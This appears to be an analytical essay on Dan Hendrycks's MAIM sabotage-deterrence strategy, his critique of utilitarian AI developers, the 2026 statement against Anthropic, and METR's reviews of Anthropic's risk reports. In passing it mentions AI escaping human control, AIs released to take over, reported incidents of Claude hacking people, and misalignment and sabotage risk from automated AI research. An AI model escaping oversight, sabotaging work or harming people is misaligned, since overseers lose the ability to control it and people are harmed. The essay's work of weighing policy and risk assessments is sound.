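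Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, objected that a state which stops its own AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If the two losses are equal, any chance of success makes continuing worthwhile.

| Cost of a sabotaged project | Attempt pays above this chance of escape, if holding back costs nothing | The same, if holding back costs 20 |
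|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | Any chance |
| 20 | 16.7% | Any chance |
| 100 | 50% | 40% |
| 300 | 75% | 70% |

Deterrence in the lower rows requires punishment well beyond the AI project, such as attacks on other assets. Abecassis notes that this kind of deterrence is more dangerous than making the project fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of the weaker claim that sabotage slows a race. They also argue that no state would race at all costs if it expected such a response, but they offer little evidence.

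The calculation leaves out the danger of losing control of the AI. Suppose a project that escapes sabotage has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster valued at −500. Escaping is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, and the required chance of escape rises from one in six to one in three. If the chance of disaster is 20%, the attempt is not worth making, whatever the chance of escape. A government that shared the view of the danger held by Hendrycks and his co-authors would hardly need deterring, so MAIM matters most for governments that do not share that view.

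### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Threats of sabotage won't stop terrorists, so the second part of the strategy aims to keep dangerous AI out of their hands. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with licences for sales, records of every transfer, and inspectors who check that the chips are where their owners say they are. They also want companies to guard their models' weights and not publish the weights of any model with expert skill in virology. Companies would check the identity of customers who want access to hazardous biology, so that real researchers can still use it.

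The three don't ask companies to keep out a superpower's spies. They think this would take years and drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Weak security also makes MAIM easier, because rivals can see what companies are doing, but a spy who can watch a project can often steal from it too.

The third part, competitiveness, lists ways for a state to stay strong. The most urgent is to make AI chips outside Taiwan, because a Chinese invasion would cut off the West's supply. The list also includes drone factories, easier visas for AI scientists, and legal duties for AI agents to take reasonable care, avoid lying and serve their users loyally. A government could also give each citizen control over a share of the country's computing capacity to keep mass automation from concentrating power.

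Competitiveness is in tension with deterrence, because a country that builds more chip factories and automates its army gives its rivals more to fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will compete anyway, and that competing over chips and drones is safer than racing to superintelligence. The CAIS Action Fund soon used all three parts of the strategy in its advice on the US government's AI Action Plan, and its announcement called them the foundation of any robust AI policy.

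### The case on podcasts

Hendrycks changed the emphasis for different listeners. The topics listed for *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence* (2025), an episode of the technology podcast No Priors, include visas for AI talent and the security of computing hardware, and MAIM takes up about five of the 36 minutes. The description of Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Rising Risks* puts hacking and virology first and treats AI's skill in virology as an immediate concern.

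Hendrycks stressed continuity with the Cold War when he spoke to a security audience on a Washington Times podcast (Washington Times, 2025). He said the West had deterred the Soviet Union, kept nuclear material from rogue actors and contained Soviet power, and could now do much the same with AI, with strategic competition replacing containment. He also said that larger models resist changes to their values more strongly, and suggested aligning AI with the votes of a randomly chosen assembly of citizens.

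Hendrycks gave his fullest interview to the legal and security publication Lawfare (*Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said he wanted a strategy to be "lying around" when officials suddenly realised how powerful AI had become. He expected little from the AI companies because he thought competition largely determined their behaviour, and he compared the safer ones to a cigarette brand with a better filter. He thought people who wanted change should pressure governments instead.

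He also put the chance of catastrophe at about 50%, down from 80% "some years ago", and said it was nice that there was now more of a strategy. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 80% he gave TIME in 2023 was conditional on an AI arms race and the new figure isn't.

### Whether rivals could see an attempt in time

A state can only sabotage a project it knows about. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would often misjudge what their rivals are building. They might mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or miss a real bid.

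Arnold thinks MAIM relies too much on counting chips and datacentres. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed far less hardware than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. Hendrycks and Schmidt open their op-ed with R1 as a warning that China is catching up, but it also shows that a rival can catch up without obvious signs.

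False alarms would be a problem even with good intelligence. Suppose, again for illustration, that a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence. Its rival's spies have a 90% chance of recognising the real bid and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless project. On average they raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three are false.

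Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a policy of sabotage makes a false alarm more likely to lead to an attack. Their better answer is that a state would start with small interventions and demand inspections before doing anything drastic.

Abecassis considers the demand for inspections circular. A state is supposed to obtain them by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this, MIRI proposes threatening assets unrelated to AI, which would be close to blackmail. The problem is probably less severe than this suggests, because ordinary spying already gives states some information. On Lawfare, Hendrycks called America "basically an open book" to Chinese intelligence. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, according to Arnold, so early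 on MAIM might restrain the United States more than China.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has suggested that thousands of AIs doing AI research without human involvement would be one clear trigger for sabotage. He expects this research would take months to produce superintelligence, leaving time to intervene.

Abecassis thinks this is too late, because the process could move much faster, according to some forecasts. Each new model also automates a little more of the research, so no single step may seem worth an attack. He recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacentres. Inspectors could monitor these more easily, but an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

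Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to be "reasonable".

The comparison with the power grid is loose, though. A vague line is tolerable when the worst violations are obvious, as a national blackout would be. An attacker knows that causing one would cross the line, wherever it is. With AI, the worst violations may not be obvious, because a company that replaces its last human researchers might look the same from outside as it did the month before.

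### Whether sabotage would escalate

Michael Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors at RAND, thinks the threat is both weak and dangerous. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other with near-paranoia, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

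Mazarr also thinks the comparison with MAD is backwards. MAD kept the peace because each side could retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas under MAIM the strike comes first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China has them. The example shows that a strong state can sabotage a weaker one, but it is much harder for two nuclear powers to sabotage each other safely.

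Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that they make those programmes harder to attack by hiding, dispersing and defending them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also favours resilience. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which requires projects to stay exposed.

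The choice between them depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no country faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, there is never a good time to strike, and resilience is the better policy. If Hendrycks is right about recursive self-improvement, hardened datacentres would protect the leader's project just when its rivals most needed to stop it.

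*Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, raised a similar objection to the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, well before MAIM was proposed. It argues that AI is more like nuclear winter, with its slow and uncertain disruption of global systems, than the sudden destruction of nuclear war. It also warns that all-or-nothing thinking made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. That warning applies more strongly to MAIM than to the 2023 statement, which only asked people to take the risk seriously. Leaders who believe that the first state to reach superintelligence wins everything have a reason to race as well as to sabotage their rivals.

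### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 Hendrycks signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. He explained why on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's podcast, where he interpreted "superintelligence" narrowly. On Lawfare he had defined it as AI vastly better than the world's experts at virtually everything intellectual.

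Signing the statement can be reconciled with MAIM. Hendrycks had dismissed a voluntary pause because nobody could enforce it, and the threat of sabotage is a way to enforce a pause. The statement and MAIM also both allow for superintelligence later, under better conditions. But the statement has no means of enforcement, so by his reasoning it would achieve little unless states backed it with inspections and threats.

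The narrow reading creates a different problem, because a company could automate all of its AI research before it had built anything vastly better than every human expert. It would then have crossed Hendrycks's line for sabotage without having built what the statement would ban. To be consistent, he has to treat the ban as covering attempts to build such a system, as well as the finished system.

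The talks between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 are relevant to MAIM for the same reason. The talks would strengthen MAIM if they led to inspections or to a shared understanding of which projects are intolerable. A general promise of restraint would be more like the unenforced treaty that Hendrycks and his co-authors expected states to break.

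## The case against AI companies, 2026

In 2025 Hendrycks compared the safer AI companies to a cigarette brand with a better filter. In 2026 he turned to the beliefs of the people who run them. *Suicidal Compassion*, which he published in AI Frontiers on 9 September, argues that a moral theory popular among AI developers could lead them to risk human extinction. Ten weeks later CAIS organised a public statement against Anthropic, the company that has done most to present itself as careful. AI Frontiers labels the essay "Guest Commentary", but CAIS launched the magazine and Hendrycks edits it, so the essay and the statement came from the same organisation.

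The theory is total utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing across all sentient beings. Hendrycks calls people who hold it "at least misled", though he doesn't think they are all bad people.

### From impartiality to replacement

A total utilitarian gives equal weight to equal amounts of pleasure, whoever feels them. This is why some utilitarians donate money to improve the lives of shrimp. Hendrycks thinks most people find such impartiality chilling when it is applied to family. He cites the philosopher Peter Singer's admiration for a doctor who called it a "failure of empathy" to love his own daughter more than other children. Hendrycks acknowledges that utilitarians can still find practical reasons to look after their own children.

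If AIs turn out to be sentient, their wellbeing counts too. They might also need far fewer resources than people to be happy, and exist in far greater numbers. Philosophers call a being that converts resources into pleasure this efficiently a "utility monster". Suppose a unit of resources gives a person 1 unit of wellbeing and an AI 1,000. Moving it from the person to the AI raises total wellbeing by 999, and if the same is true of every unit, maximizing the total means giving all resources to the AIs.

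Hendrycks is right that this follows, even if it's uncertain whether AIs are sentient. If the chance that they are is only 1%, the expected gain from giving the unit to an AI is 10, still ten times what the person would get. But if there is also a 2% chance that the AI would feel 1,000 units of misery instead, the expected value falls to −10. A total utilitarian who can't tell which case is more likely has a reason to wait.

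Utilitarians have another reason for caution, which is that a superintelligence that escaped control would pursue whatever goals its training had left it with, and these might have nothing to do with anyone's wellbeing. So someone who wants a universe full of happy AIs has to solve much the same control problem as someone who wants humans to survive. This may help explain why effective altruists, whose utilitarian-leaning philanthropic movement Hendrycks criticises, have worried so much about human extinction.

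### What Shulman and Bostrom proposed

Hendrycks's main textual evidence is *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a 2021 paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. He quotes their remark that in the long run total wellbeing "would be much greater" in a world populated by digital "super-beneficiaries", their name for utility monsters. The quotation is accurate, but it describes what would maximise total wellbeing, and Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend maximising it. They warn in the abstract that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that a naive way of respecting them "could be disastrous for humanity".

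"Sharing the World with Digital Minds", by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, compares three ways of dividing the world's resources: everything for humans, everything for super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% for super-beneficiaries and 0.01% for humans. It favours raising the chances of the third. For a total utilitarian, the third is almost as good as the second, and it could also be good by ordinary human standards because digital minds would make the world enormously richer. If total resources grew a millionfold, 0.01% would be 100 times everything humanity has now.

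Hendrycks mentions this split but calls it a way to sidestep an unpopular conclusion, with humans left in "a terrarium". He leaves out that Shulman and Bostrom offer it partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality, which someone certain of total utilitarianism wouldn't need. He also argues that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that utilitarians forced to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs. That may be true of strict utilitarians, but it is his own prediction, and Shulman and Bostrom don't argue for it.

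He draws a similar inference from terms used at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former research centre. Its staff sometimes distinguished threats to all intelligent life that began on Earth ("x-risk") from threats to humans in particular ("hx-risk"). Hendrycks thinks the distinction played down human extinction. But anyone who fears that AIs will replace people needs a term for that danger, such as "hx-risk".

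### Successionists and the "insider threat"

Hendrycks calls the belief that AIs should replace humans "successionism" and attributes it to some accelerationists and utilitarians. Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible, and some regard it as humanity's rightful heir. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement under the name Beff Jezos, has called it "counter-productive" to stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". Hendrycks sees this as surrendering to selection for fitness.

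He considers utilitarians the greater danger because they are more common and their views sound kinder. His numbers come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than people, and that about 5% would accept it because they expect AIs to be fitter. The essay cites no survey to support these estimates. A person can expect AIs to be morally better without being a total utilitarian, so the 10% isn't a count of utilitarians.

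Hendrycks has better evidence about influence. Many of the people who shape the values of leading models have roots in effective altruism, and by his account they are most concentrated at Anthropic and have led alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction, but he fears they would risk it. He imagines that the public votes to keep humans in charge of society, and that utilitarian employees release AIs able to take over because they think human control would deprive future AIs of too much happiness.

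To show that this isn't far-fetched, Hendrycks quotes two writers connected with the think tank Forethought. Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson has written that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AIs, though Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single person. The essay doesn't place either writer at an AI company, so the quotations are weak evidence of a threat from inside one.

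"Insider threat" is a security term for employees who might misuse their access. Hendrycks applies it to a belief, utilitarianism, and suggests that the US government may need to block its influence once AIs can do most AI research and companies depend less on their staff. He doesn't explain how officials would identify a dangerous utilitarian. The plan would also give a government great power over what AIs value, and he and his co-authors warned in 2023 that concentrating control over AI makes tyranny easier. Waiting until then also seems late, since he thinks people are most likely to lose control when AI research is automated.

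Rules about conduct would be easier to defend. A company could publish the values it trains into its models and require several people to approve any change to them. Such rules would restrain a utilitarian, an accelerationist or a foreign spy without the company asking about anyone's philosophy.

### Eigenism

Hendrycks's alternative is Eigenism, which weights a person's care for others by how closely they are connected to that person. It resembles Hamilton's rule for kin selection, with connection in place of genetic relatedness.

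Suppose a parent gives their child a weight of 1 and each stranger a weight of 0.2. A medicine could give either the child 10 units of wellbeing or three strangers 6 units each. A total utilitarian compares 10 with 18 and helps the strangers. The Eigenist parent compares 10 with 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 and helps the child. If the medicine could help ten strangers, their weighted benefit would be 12, and the parent should help them. The weights are invented, but they show how the theory avoids both complete selfishness and complete impartiality.

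The same sum can test whether Eigenism protects humans from utility monsters. Suppose a human stranger keeps the weight of 0.2, an AI has a weight of 0.001, and a unit of resources brings the human 1 unit of wellbeing.

| Wellbeing the AI gets from the same unit | Total utilitarianism: AI against human | Eigenism: AI against human |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 against 1 | 0.01 against 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 against 1 | 0.1 against 0.2 |
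| 1,000 | 1,000 against 1 | 1 against 0.2 |

In the last row, the AI wins under both theories. Weighting by connection raises the efficiency an AI needs to win, here to more than 200 times a human's, but the problem remains unless the weight is zero or the theory limits how much the AI's wellbeing can count. The weight may not stay small, because someone who talks to an AI every day might feel closer to it than to most strangers.

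Effective altruists who discussed the essay online objected that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would have disliked. Rejecting a principle because of its consequences is a normal way to argue in ethics, but the slavery example shows that widespread dislike isn't enough. Hendrycks has a stronger political argument, that a few employees shouldn't impose a theory most of the public rejects. It doesn't require impartiality to be false, though it would also apply to anyone who imposed Eigenism.

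The same critics worried that weighting by connection could excuse prejudice, since many people feel closer to others of their own sex, race or nation. Hendrycks denies that Eigenism supports racism. To support that denial, he needs to explain which connections count and why, because a theory based only on people's existing attachments would include their prejudices too.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

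*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such AI or a few could use it to gain too much power. They accuse the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company" and is trying to amass power "in the name of the greater good".

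The phrase about the greater good recalls the September essay, although the statement doesn't mention utilitarianism. Hendrycks made the link clearer in a comment reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), where he warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three Fields medallists. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence, signed alongside Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Igor Babuschkin also signed. He co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic that Hendrycks has advised.

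In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that it had "joined a rare coalition". But six days later, in the CAIS newsletter *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that CAIS had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The newsletter is more accurate, since even the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. The press release made it look as if CAIS had joined an existing movement, whose breadth gives the statement much of its authority.

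Verdon also signed, ten weeks after Hendrycks's essay presented him as a successionist. His signature is consistent with that description, because Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", and Verdon can oppose one company's dominance without wanting humans to stay in charge. But his signature adds little weight to a warning about AI escaping human control.

### The race to self-improving AI

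Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. CAIS says the company also pitched self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

There is good evidence that Anthropic is automating its research. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for CAIS's lobbying arm, published a list of complaints about the company. He pointed out that its model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, that the company spends heavily on computing power to speed up AI research, and that it has made computing deals worth $500 billion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced the reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Amodei called these activities ordinary business and said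 they predated the call to pace AI development.

Amodei's larger defence is the "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that safety can be profitable and its rivals copy it. He argued that this works far better when the careful company is at the frontier. Anthropic has also asked for limits that would apply to every company. In June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, it called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Anthropic's co-founders also signed the July letter in which AI company employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI, according to Fortune (2026).

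Anthropic's position therefore seems to be that it would slow down if its rivals had to as well. This is consistent, and it fits what Hendrycks has long said about how competition makes companies behave. Soares, posting as So8res, took up the point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He isn't sure what a company should do in such circumstances, but argues that a company that chooses to build superintelligence must do everything in its power to change them. When a television interviewer asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei was less blunt than the prospectus. Soares complained that the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

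### Branding and safety pledges

Anthropic's record does not fully match the caution it advertises. Just before the shares began trading, its president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at the Nasdaq that a "safety-first" culture set it apart. Calvin cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking people were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later retreated from the letter, and Dario Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* also noted a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

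The charge about weakened pledges concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic had promised to hold back models, regardless of what competitors did, unless it could guarantee adequate protection in advance. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Attack of the Fanboy reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said stopping would help nobody while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic instead promised to disclose more about risks, to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

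"Weakened" is accurate, because the promise to delay now depends on Anthropic being ahead. If Anthropic led by two months and paused for three, a rival would overtake it after two, and it would no longer have a reason to wait. "Quietly" is unfair as a description of the February change, since Kaplan defended it in public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists later changes to the policy, including a new threshold for automated AI research.

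Calvin also criticized a separate "frontier compliance framework", saying it contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. That gap matters because automated AI research would take place inside the company. Amodei defended both the framework and the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

### Lobbying

CAIS says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. One example is the changes it requested to SB 1047 in 2024. More recent evidence is a draft federal bill, leaked in October 2026, that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous AI system. Mowshowitz, a commentator who often praises the company, thought the draft was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted it was better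 than passing no bill.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a post about the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language at policymakers' request. He said it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing AI were too new to include. Mowshowitz replied that a draft bill shows what its author is prepared to accept.

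Amodei admitted that the company could have handled the draft better. But he pointed to its support for SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and said it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. His other examples of costly choices included using strict biological safeguards, delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

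Self-interest is hard to separate from principle here. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. Restrictions would hurt competitors that give such models away, but they would also make dangerous models easier to control. Hendrycks has opposed publishing the weights of models with expert skill in virology. The draft bill is stronger evidence of self-interest, because overriding state laws would reduce the company's obligations.

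Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly. Amodei's defence, addressed to Calvin, came a month earlier. After the share sale, a spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center".

### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has examined Anthropic's safety case more closely than most of the people who signed. In its August 2026 report, the company judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't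 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The three reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, which makes the reviewers' criticism more credible as outside evidence. However, they judged only one report and didn't compare Anthropic with other companies. Neither did the statement's signatories, so "not a safe AI company" could be true of Anthropic and all its rivals.

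Anthropic's own assessment of the risk from its models' misaligned actions has become less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", while the 2026 rating was "low".

METR has also studied the statement's central danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the claim in its February report that this risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

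Outsiders can't fully check that judgement. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't yet capable enough, it should rise as they improve, unless Anthropic's safeguards improve too.
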